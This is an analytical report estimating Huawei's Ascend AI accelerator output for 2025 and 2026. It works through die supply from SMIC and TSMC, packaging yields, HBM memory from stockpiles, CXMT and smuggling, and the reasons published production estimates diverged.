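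A photograph of the die is not enough to identify its manufacturer. Tom's Hardware used one to report that the 910B die measures 21.32 × 31.22 mm, but also repeated the belief that SMIC had made it. The later samples all had TSMC dies. A laboratory can cut through the chip and measure its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner did this with a Kirin made on N+3 and found that the finest wires were 32.5 nanometers apart, compared with about 40 on a similar TSMC process. SMIC's older N+2 process has about the same spacing as TSMC's in that layer, so a laboratory has to compare other features too. These measurements can't show how many dies failed.

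### Packaging in China

The 910C also needs packaging similar to CoWoS. The Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience in assembling chips, and Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength for China. Much less is known publicly about their capacity for this kind of packaging than about TSMC's, but Huawei needs a fairly modest amount. If 14 910Cs fit on a packaging wafer, as Morgan Stanley assumes for Nvidia's B300, producing a million finished 910Cs a year at a 75% yield would take about 8,000 wafers per month. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was about 10,000 wafers per month in 2022. The 950PR may need less of this packaging, because Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that its memory is not HBM and sits farther from the compute dies.

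Packaging yield is a bigger concern. Epoch AI assumes 80%, close to CSIS's 75% and well below TSMC's. At 75%, each finished 910C uses an average of 2.7 good dies instead of two. Raising the yield from 75% to 95% would produce 27% more accelerators from the same dies.

The packages will probably become harder to make. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a possible way around SMIC's limits. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors in the same area. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If the 970 has four dies of the 950's size instead of two, the same supply of dies will make half as many accelerators, and any increase in packaging failures would reduce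 that number further.

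## How many accelerators can China's memory supply support?

Memory has probably limited Huawei's output more than compute dies have. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 accelerators that year because it couldn't get memory for more.

The earlier memory formula also applies to Ascends, with HBM stacks in place of gigabytes. But each Ascend model works only with certain kinds of memory, so an analyst can't just use the formula once on China's total HBM supply. HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4 are successive generations, each faster than the one before. Huawei's stockpile is mostly HBM2E, which is too slow for the Ascend 950DT, the second version of the 950. The table shows how Epoch AI matches accelerators with memory.

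| Accelerator | Memory | Gigabytes | Source in Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 4 stacks of 16 GB | 64 | Stockpile |
| Ascend 910C | 8 stacks of 16 GB | 128 | Stockpile, HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 stacks of 24 GB | 96 | Chinese HBM, HBM smuggled in 2026 |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 128 | Ordinary DRAM |

Huawei also lists a 950DT with 144 GB, which would need taller stacks. Epoch AI assumes the 2026 chips are the 96 GB version because Chinese manufacturers are more likely to be able to make 8-high stacks than 12-high ones. If Huawei made the 144 GB version instead, the same memory supply would equip a third fewer accelerators.

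### The stockpile

On December 2, 2024, the US government announced restrictions on HBM sales to China, and suppliers had until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold Chinese customers 11.4 million stacks, seven million of them in that month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million if 80% survive packaging.

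Accounts differ on whether the rule covers HBM2E, which affects whether Huawei could refill the stockpile. Patel and colleagues write that it covers memory more advanced than HBM2E. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, write that it covers HBM2E too. The 2026 account fits events better, since Samsung would have had little reason to rush to ship millions of HBM2E stacks before a deadline that didn't apply to them.

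Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, then subtracts those Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 to estimate how many were left for 2026.

| Step | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share | 80% of 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Used in 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 80% yield | 1.5 million |
| Used in 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 80% yield | 6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | | 2.8 million |

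At the same packaging yield, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Because the remainder is small, it is sensitive to the numbers used to calculate it. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the remainder would support only 150,000 910Cs, and if it got 90%, 410,000. A lower packaging yield lowers the estimate in two ways, because Huawei would have used more stacks already and would get fewer accelerators from the rest. At CSIS's 75% yield, the remainder would support 215,000 910Cs.

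The starting date matters even more. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and their 2025 total includes 653,000 910Cs. If the accelerators from both years all drew on the same 13 million stacks, Huawei would have had enough memory left for only about 60,000 910Cs. That would explain why Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it lasts into 2026.

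Huawei's own plans suggest a different split between the years. Its target of 600,000 910Cs for 2026 was roughly twice its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates nearly the reverse, with 610,000 in 2025 and 280,000 in 2026 before allowing for smuggling. But if Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, Epoch AI's subtraction leaves enough memory for 590,000 in 2026. Either way, the stockpile limits the two-year total to about 900,000, so overestimating 2025 production lowers the 2026 estimate by the same amount.

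### From CXMT's wafers to stacks

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C accelerators.

By June 2026, SemiAnalysis had a more detailed forecast. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers per month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect it to use nearly 30,000 per month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. They put its yield for 8-high HBM3 at 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking and packaging, or about 25% overall.

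To convert those wafers into stacks, the calculation below uses the die size from the earlier HBM example, which gives 500 dies of 3 GB per wafer. That is enough for 62.5 stacks of eight dies, of which 15.6 work at a 25% yield. The last column uses a 70% yield, which is roughly SK Hynix's yield according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

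| Method | Wafers | Stacks at 25% yield | Stacks at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 wafers per month all year | 360,000 | 5.6 million | 15.8 million |
| Steady ramp from 5,000 to 30,000 | 210,000 | 3.3 million | 9.2 million |
| Steady ramp with a five-month lag | 106,000 | 1.7 million | 4.6 million |

All six results come from the same capacity forecast, but the largest is more than nine times the smallest. The last row covers wafers started from August 2025 to July 2026, to allow for the lag between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an accelerator. The count for the 2025 months is based on the assumption that CXMT's HBM production rose steadily from zero at the start of the year.

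The lag matters much more for CXMT than for SK Hynix or Samsung because CXMT is growing so fast. Epoch AI also treats the wafer figures as year-end rates and applies the five-month lag. Together, the two adjustments reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four, compared with a factor of 3.4 in the table.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's stacks and all of those from XMC, a smaller manufacturer. It models XMC as making a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. With 1.7 million stacks from CXMT and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei could make about 280,000 950DTs. Epoch AI estimates 240,000.

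At the same packaging yield, CXMT would need to make about 1.4 million stacks for 240,000 950DTs. SemiAnalysis forecast two million stacks in 2025, but the two forecasts nearly agree on the amount of memory because the stacks are different sizes. At 24 GB each, 1.4 million stacks hold 34 million gigabytes, while two million of the 16 GB stacks used in a 910C hold 32 million. This agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

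### Is CXMT making HBM in volume?

The reported yields are consistent with the model. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%. They described it as the share of chips that meet specifications, which could mean memory dies or finished stacks. If they meant dies, a 70% stacking yield would reduce the overall yield to between 14% and 21%, and CXMT's output would be lower than in the table.

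The timing is more doubtful. DIGITIMES reported an earlier timetable in which CXMT would start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, but CXMT seems to be ahead of schedule on HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division were testing it by September 2026 and could use it in products in 2027. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months.

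None of this adds to the number of accelerators finished in 2026, because a wafer started in November would not be part of a finished accelerator until around April 2027. The 2026 estimate depends on HBM3, and Wang and colleagues thought in June that CXMT was still struggling to produce even 8-high HBM3 stacks steadily. They also saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E.

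*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. That is hard to reconcile with 240,000 950DTs, which contain nearly a million working stacks. Huawei ships HBM under its own name but has not named the manufacturer, so the brand doesn't show whether CXMT made it. A teardown of several 950DTs would be better evidence than any of the wafer forecasts.

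### Why CXMT doesn't make more

CXMT has enough wafer capacity to make much more HBM. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, so HBM would take less than 9% of it. If half of that capacity went to HBM for a full year, CXMT would produce about 33 million stacks even at a 25% yield, enough for 6.6 million 950DTs. It would first need much more equipment for making the vertical connections that run through HBM dies but not ordinary DRAM dies.

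CXMT would also lose money by switching from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM currently has much higher profit margins than CXMT's HBM and yields more bits per wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that an HBM3 die is three or four times as large as an ordinary DRAM die. The prospectus for CXMT's 2026 stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

Wang and colleagues expect pressure from the Chinese government to shift more wafers to HBM anyway. This makes CXMT's output harder to forecast than SK Hynix's, because it depends on government decisions as well as prices and equipment. An order from Beijing in early 2026 would have had little effect on accelerator production that year, but it could raise production considerably in 2027.

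### XMC

XMC (Wuhan Xinxin), a contract chipmaker, has worked on HBM since 2024. In March of that year it invited bids for a production line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers per month, the South China Morning Post reported. That happens to equal a tenth of CXMT's expected HBM capacity at the end of 2026, the ratio Epoch AI assumes.

The ratio could still be wrong for the full year. A tenth of the 106,000 CXMT wafers in the earlier table is 10,600, but a line running at 3,000 wafers per month would process 36,000 in a year. At CXMT's yield, 36,000 wafers could supply memory for about 110,000 950DTs instead of about 33,000.

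However, Tom's Hardware describes XMC's project as developing packaging for HBM. If XMC stacks memory dies that CXMT made, adding its wafers to CXMT's would count the same memory twice. XMC's priorities may also be changing. DIGITIMES reported that a state-backed investor took control of XMC in June 2026, and that in September XMC announced a ten-year plan for 3D integration, optical chips and specialty processes. The 3D integration work could include stacked memory, but XMC's future HBM output is very uncertain.

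### Inferring smuggling from revenue

Smugglers don't publish shipment figures, so Epoch AI looks for traces of their sales in company accounts. Two distributors of Samsung memory allegedly helped restricted HBM reach China, and both publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI estimates what each would normally earn and treats the rest as sales of smuggled memory:

gigabytes = (actual revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per gigabyte

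The estimate of smuggled memory assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei, which is enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. Huawei also had the stockpile that year, so in the model the smuggled memory frees an equal amount of the stockpile for use in 2026, raising that year's 910C total from 280,000 to 430,000. Smuggling in 2026 adds 80,000 950DTs.

Working backward from those figures through the yield and Huawei's share gives about $450 million of unusual revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario.

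The price is probably too low, since Reuters' sources said that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to memory for only 50,000 910Cs and 27,000 950DTs. However, some of the markup may go to intermediaries other than the distributors.

Normal revenue is also hard to define when prices are rising. CXMT's average selling price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026. A distributor that sold the same amount of legal memory as before would report much higher revenue, and the method could misclassify the increase as smuggling.

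The estimate could be too low because it misses sales through other channels. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the two distributors had stopped, because their revenue had returned to normal. But Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3, partly through offices and partners in other countries. Those sales wouldn't appear in the two distributors' accounts.

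Epoch AI may also have counted some smuggled memory twice. It treats all 13 million stacks as a stockpile from before the controls. Patel and colleagues reached that total in September 2025 by adding 1.6 million stacks from "other providers and methods of shipment" to Samsung's direct sales, and some of those added stacks could have arrived after the controls began. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025 comes to about 1.9 million stacks of 16 GB, so most of that estimate could already be included in the 13 million.

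### An accelerator without HBM

The largest part of Huawei's 2026 output, the planned 750,000 950PRs, seems to need no HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities.

If those chips had used HBM, they would have needed about five million 24 GB stacks, or three times CXMT's output in the example above. With ordinary DRAM, their memory would take roughly 9,000 wafers per month, or 3% of CXMT's average capacity in 2026, assuming CXMT gets three times as many bits from each wafer as it does from HBM at a 25% yield. The real figure is probably lower, because ordinary DRAM has better yields.

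The disadvantage is that the 950PR moves data between its memory and compute dies more slowly, at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for the 910C and 4 for the 950DT. Memory speed matters less when a language model is reading a prompt, a stage called prefill, because the model processes many words at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. It matters more when the model writes its answer, a stage called decode, because the model has to read its stored parameters again and again. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and is reserving the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

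A production count weights the two chips equally, because each is one accelerator with the same compute die. A data center that ran only 950PRs would generate answers much more slowly than one would expect from those counts. But with the 950PR, China's HBM supply no longer caps the number of Ascends. SMIC's die supply and customer demand are more likely to limit production of this model.

### Huawei's 2026 total

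Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile left after 2025 | 280,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile saved by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Only 16% of the units use Chinese HBM, while 34% depend on foreign HBM from the stockpile or smugglers.

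The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but this only weakly confirms it, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei shipment plan. The memory calculation covers only the other 750,000 chips, and most of the doubts about those would lower the number. Without the two smuggling items, the total is 1.27 million. If the stockpile also had only enough left for 60,000 910Cs, the total falls to 1.05 million. If Chinese HBM also came too late for any 950DTs in 2026, it falls to 810,000, about the same as in 2025.

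Epoch AI's total could also be too low. Huawei's plan for 600,000 910Cs would raise it to 1.67 million. Those chips would need about 1.7 million more memory stacks than the model provides, which Huawei could have if it made fewer 910Cs in 2025 or smuggled in more stacks than the distributors' accounts suggest. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would also need 1.5 million of the older compute dies, and its stockpile of them is running out.

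Other Chinese designers share the memory that Huawei doesn't get. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, they received 2.6 million stacks from the stockpile and will get about 410,000 from CXMT in the example above. The CXMT stacks would equip only about 80,000 accelerators with four stacks each. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, and Tom's Hardware names memory as one of the main obstacles. At four stacks each, these would require 2.5 million stacks, nearly all of the non-Huawei share of the stockpile, even if none of that share had been used before 2026.

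Price increases suggest that the shortage is real. By September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production, according to Reuters.

### The forecast that output would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 if no one smuggled in more HBM. They also wrote that Huawei could not make a million in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly twice its estimate of 800,000 for 2025.

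The forecast was more accurate for accelerators with HBM than for the total. Epoch AI's 2026 figure includes 750,000 accelerators with HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025, and only 520,000 without smuggling. Its estimate of 240,000 with Chinese HBM is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues expected. The 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese memory add up to 990,000, just under their limit of a million.

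They missed Huawei's 950PR. They had considered slower memory such as LPDDR but dismissed it as unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. That may prove correct for an accelerator that has to handle all of that work, but Huawei built the 950PR for the part that needs less bandwidth. The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

They also expected the stockpile to run out sooner than Epoch AI does. If it runs out in 2026, Huawei will lose the memory for 430,000 910Cs a year, but total output need not fall. With the same steady ramp and five-month lag, CXMT would produce about 385,000 wafers for 2027 accelerators, 3.6 times as many as for 2026. If yield stayed at 25%, those wafers would provide six million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall to 70% in 2027. Together with XMC's output, that share would still be enough for about 960,000 accelerators with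 96 GB each, or 640,000 with 144 GB.

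## Why did estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ fivefold?

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascends to Nvidia's 1 million. Most of the others fell between 700,000 and 805,000, and a count published after the year ended came to 812,000. The Commerce figure may still be about right for accelerators with Chinese-made compute dies, but neither official who gave it described it that way.

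### The published figures

In April 2025, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that they expected Huawei to deliver more than 800,000 910B and 910C chips that year, according to TrendForce. In May, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported an estimate by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho. Rakesh put combined shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C "potentially at 700k+ units" (Saleem, *Mizuho*) and SMIC's yield at about 30%.

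The 200,000 figure appeared in June in two versions. In one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those used in AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). That number can't be right if it includes phone chips, since Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

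About a week later, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, testified to a House subcommittee. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Another member called the figure surprisingly small. Some later accounts dropped the qualifications. For example, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as "just 200,000" instead of as an upper limit.

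Nvidia gave its figure in a 2025 report to the US government while it was seeking permission to sell better chips in China. The Wire China, a business news magazine, reviewed the report and found that Nvidia had compiled estimates from CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others, with no new modeling. Nvidia's range for Huawei's 2024 sales, 200,000 to 450,000, matches the range of published 910B estimates that Epoch AI lists for that year.

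The table also includes a later count by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters obtained and Khaleej Times published in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

| Source | Date | Figure for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | April 2025 | over 800,000 | 910B and 910C deliveries |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 or more | 910A, 910B and 910C units |
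| Commerce Department | June 2025 | at or below 200,000 | Ascend production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Huawei AI chips sold |
| Epoch AI | later synthesis | about 800,000 | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |
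| IDC | reported April 2026 | about 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped |

Epoch AI's figure combines other analysts' estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm the 805,000. It relies mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C because SemiAnalysis published much more detail than the others.

### Capacity and shipments

Kessler gave Huawei's production capacity, while most of the others counted deliveries or sales. That should make Kessler's number larger, not smaller. With the capacity to make 200,000 Ascends, Huawei could have shipped 800,000 only if it had started the year with 600,000 finished chips in stock. A stock that large is very unlikely, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 450,000 in all of 2024, and Patel and colleagues count 507,000 shipped.

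The difference between production and sales is probably much smaller. Cambricon produced 9% more chips than it sold in 2025. If Huawei did the same, 805,000 chips shipped would correspond to about 875,000 produced.

### Dies from SMIC and dies from TSMC

Epoch AI suggests that Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely in China's own supply chain. If that were strictly true, even 200,000 would be too high, because Huawei's 2025 accelerators depended on foreign HBM. The explanation fits the other evidence better if Commerce counted every accelerator with SMIC dies, wherever its memory came from.

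The calculation below assumes that 200,000 of the 805,000 Ascends had SMIC dies and the other 605,000 used TSMC-made dies from the bank. It also assumes that every 2024 Ascend used dies from the bank, that 50,000 of those Ascends were 910Cs, and that package yield is 75%.

| Step | TSMC dies |
|---|---|
| Die bank | 2.90 million |
| Used for 507,000 Ascends in 2024 | 0.74 million |
| Used for 605,000 Ascends in 2025 | 1.46 million |
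| Left for 2026 | 0.70 million |

At the 2025 rate of use, the remainder would last about six months. This agrees with SemiAnalysis's September 2025 forecast that the bank would run out within nine months.

Nvidia's report also fits this reading. It estimated that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month. If output rose steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to that rate at the end of 2026, SMIC would make 600,000 over the two years, but only 150,000 in 2025. So the highest and lowest estimates may imply similar numbers of SMIC-made 910Cs, although SMIC's 910Bs would add to Nvidia's total.

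A capacity of 200,000 is also easy to derive from published figures. At CSIS's die yield of 20%, a wafer makes 5.8 finished 910Cs, so 3,000 wafers a month would make about 209,000 a year. That is 15% of the 20,000 advanced wafers a month that CSIS attributed to SMIC in early 2025. Commerce hasn't explained its method, so this calculation shows only that the number is possible. If SMIC's capacity averaged 32,500 wafers a month over the year and the yield was 40%, the same 15% share would make about 680,000.

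Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure as "significantly off the mark", and their objection applies to SMIC's production too. They expected SMIC alone to make many more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. Excluding TSMC's dies therefore reconciles Commerce's estimate with the shipment counts, but not with SemiAnalysis's expectations for SMIC's production.

In 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC made most of the 910B's dies and that TSMC's contribution was relatively small, but a year later it wrote that Huawei relied on a stockpile of TSMC-made dies through 2024 and 2025.

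### Dies and packages

Headlines have given different numbers for the same stock of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* used the word "chips" for dies. CSIS calculated that these dies would make a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* used the lower figure.

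Bloomberg's figures are easy to misread in the same way. Its sources said that Huawei would make up to a million Ascend dies in 2025 and about 300,000 910Cs. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000 dies and leave 400,000 for 910Bs. The total would be 700,000 accelerators before losses, which matches Bernstein's and Mizuho's estimates. A reader who mistook the million dies for accelerators would overestimate output by 43%.

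Nvidia's figure of one million could come from a similar mistake, but that is a guess. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend accelerators in 2025 with enough memory. Their figure, Bloomberg's die count and CSIS's calculation are not estimates of sales.

### 910Bs and 910Cs

Bloomberg's estimate of 300,000 covers only the 910C, while SemiAnalysis's 805,000 also includes the 910B. SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C alone is 653,000, still about twice Bloomberg's. Other differences in definition don't explain the remaining gap, since both estimates include dies Huawei had in stock.

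Estimates with similar totals can still differ in their mix of accelerators. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but its mix requires 39% more dies and, by Epoch AI's conversion, provides about 40% more computing power.

McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who helped design the US chip controls, seems to have mixed up some of these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). McGuire wrote that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators in 2025. In its September article, SemiAnalysis had estimated 805,000 for 2025 and said that Chinese-made HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026. McGuire also used 400,000 910Cs as a median case and called 800,000 double the highest public estimate, although the Journal had reported more than 800,000 Ascends eight months earlier.

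### Forecasts and the count afterward

Most of the estimates were forecasts, but their timing explains little of the spread. The number the Journal's sources gave in April 2025 was within about 2% of IDC's count a year later. Kessler had the advantage of testifying two months after them. At an even pace of 800,000 a year, Huawei would have delivered about 360,000 Ascends by the day of the hearing. The real number was probably lower, because Huawei had trouble getting 910Cs out for much of the year, according to The Japan Times.

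IDC's count for Cambricon gives some reason to trust its Huawei figure. IDC put Cambricon's shipments at around 116,000, and the company's annual report lists 117,436 units sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,000 of those were small chips for use outside data centers, which would make IDC's count about 5% too high. But Huawei doesn't publish its sales, so IDC's figure for Huawei could be much further off.

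Revenue also supports the higher estimates. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's 2025 chip revenue at $7.5 billion. If nearly all of that came from Ascends, 812,000 units would have sold for an average of about $9,200, slightly more than the $8,500 that Epoch AI calculates for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. With only 200,000 units, the average would be $37,500, about the price of an Nvidia Blackwell. This check can't distinguish 800,000 units from a million, which would imply an average of $7,500.

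Lutnick's version, a limit of 200,000 for the whole country, is the hardest to defend. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators from Chinese companies in 2025, and Alibaba's chip division alone shipped 265,000. Even if foreign factories made some of the dies, Lutnick's limit looks far too low.

IDC's total doesn't show the mix of models. If 300,000 of the 812,000 were 910Cs, as Bloomberg's sources said, Huawei's output was equivalent to about 410,000 H100s. With SemiAnalysis's proportions, it was equivalent to about 560,000.

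### What the publishers had to gain

Nvidia, which wanted to sell in China, argued in its report that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's sales would rise sharply if Nvidia stayed shut out. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. An Nvidia spokesperson declined to discuss the report with The Wire China, but said that China's ability to make competitive AI systems at scale was a fact, and pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware.

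Critics objected more to the conclusion Nvidia drew from its figure of a million chips than to the figure itself. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist who supports the controls, told The Wire China that Huawei and Nvidia chips aren't comparable one for one, and that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress. McGuire calculated that even 800,000 910Cs would have only 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 production. On the same basis, a million would have 6.6%. So even if Nvidia's count were right, Huawei would still be far from meeting world demand.

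Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, thought the TSMC stockpile was evidence against Nvidia's argument, because Huawei would have had no reason to go to TSMC if it could get that many dies in China. Heim also compared the two to three million "chips" in the stockpile with the more than 60 million 910C-equivalents he expected the US to produce in 2025 and 2026. He accepted that there are good arguments against export controls, but said Nvidia was confusing people with technical terms instead of making those arguments.

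US officials had reasons to prefer a low number in June 2025, when lawmakers were asking whether the controls worked. Kessler warned against taking comfort from it, saying that China was catching up quickly. By December the administration was defending its decision to allow H200 sales. House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that this decision took account of much higher estimates, which had Huawei's capacity for 910Cs reaching "a few million" in 2026. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked Lutnick for the analysis behind the decision.

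Going from 200,000 to a few million in one year would require at least a tenfold increase, but the two numbers may measure different things. Patel and colleagues estimated that China's advanced factories could make enough dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory weren't a constraint, so "a few million" is believable as an estimate of die capacity. As a forecast of finished 910Cs, it is far above Huawei's reported plan of 600,000.

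Analysts also have interests, but these don't predict their estimates very well. SemiAnalysis sells data and has argued for stricter controls on memory, and the Mizuho estimate appeared in a note recommending Nvidia's shares. Yet SemiAnalysis published one of the highest counts, and McGuire deliberately chose a high count to show that the argument for controls didn't depend on a low one. Huawei might have been expected to boast, but its chief executive told Chinese state media in June 2025 that the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements.

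### What has come out since

The evidence since 2025 supports a total of around 800,000 accelerators but is much less informative about how many had SMIC dies. The TSMC dies and Korean memory in TechInsights' 910C samples show that at least some of the accelerators in the shipment counts weren't wholly Chinese. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand, but this is consistent with any of the estimates.

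Reports about customers are only slightly more useful. Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* describes technology companies planning to use the 950PR more widely than earlier Ascend chips. This suggests state-backed buyers took a large part of the 2025 output, which would fit the "buy Chinese" directives that local governments attached to new computing centers.

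Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict the Commerce figure. Those chips need SMIC dies, but the 950PR is much smaller than the 910C. At the defect density that gives the 910C's dies a 20% yield, the wafers for 750,000 950PRs would make about 220,000 910Cs. If defects are twice as common on the 950PR's newer process, Huawei would need enough wafers for about 450,000 910Cs. Teardowns of a large random sample of 2025 Ascends could settle the question.

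Commerce doesn't appear to have revised its figure. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), written testimony for a July 2026 House hearing, gives no estimate of Huawei's production for any year. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, mentions no new estimate in its report on the hearing, which was mostly about enforcement.

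## How are production estimates used in forecasts of computing power?

Forecasters use accelerator counts to estimate how much computing power the world will have for training and running AI models. The calculation for each year is:

computing power at year-end = computing power a year earlier + accelerators installed × performance per accelerator − retirements

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and converts them to 23 million H100-equivalents, an average of 3.9 each. It converts Huawei's expected 1.5 million accelerators to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, with 26 times as much total computing power.

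Huawei's total can be reproduced from its expected chip production. An Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, and Epoch AI rates the 910C at about 0.77 of an H100. The 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs expected for 2026 therefore add up to roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents.

Nvidia's total computing power depends heavily on how many Rubins it makes. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI puts Rubin's speed at 35 petaflops (35,000 trillion operations per second) for 4-bit numbers. If its 8-bit speed is half of that, a Rubin is worth about 8.8 H100s. An average of 3.9 H100s per accelerator would then mean that 22% of Nvidia's accelerators are Rubins, if the rest are B300s. TrendForce's latest forecast gives the same share.

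These ratings also show how much computing power each component can support. The table uses Morgan Stanley's packages per wafer and ignores yield losses.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents each | Packages per CoWoS wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer | H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.0 | 27 | 27 | 7 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 14 | 35 | 9 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 8 | 71 | 31 |

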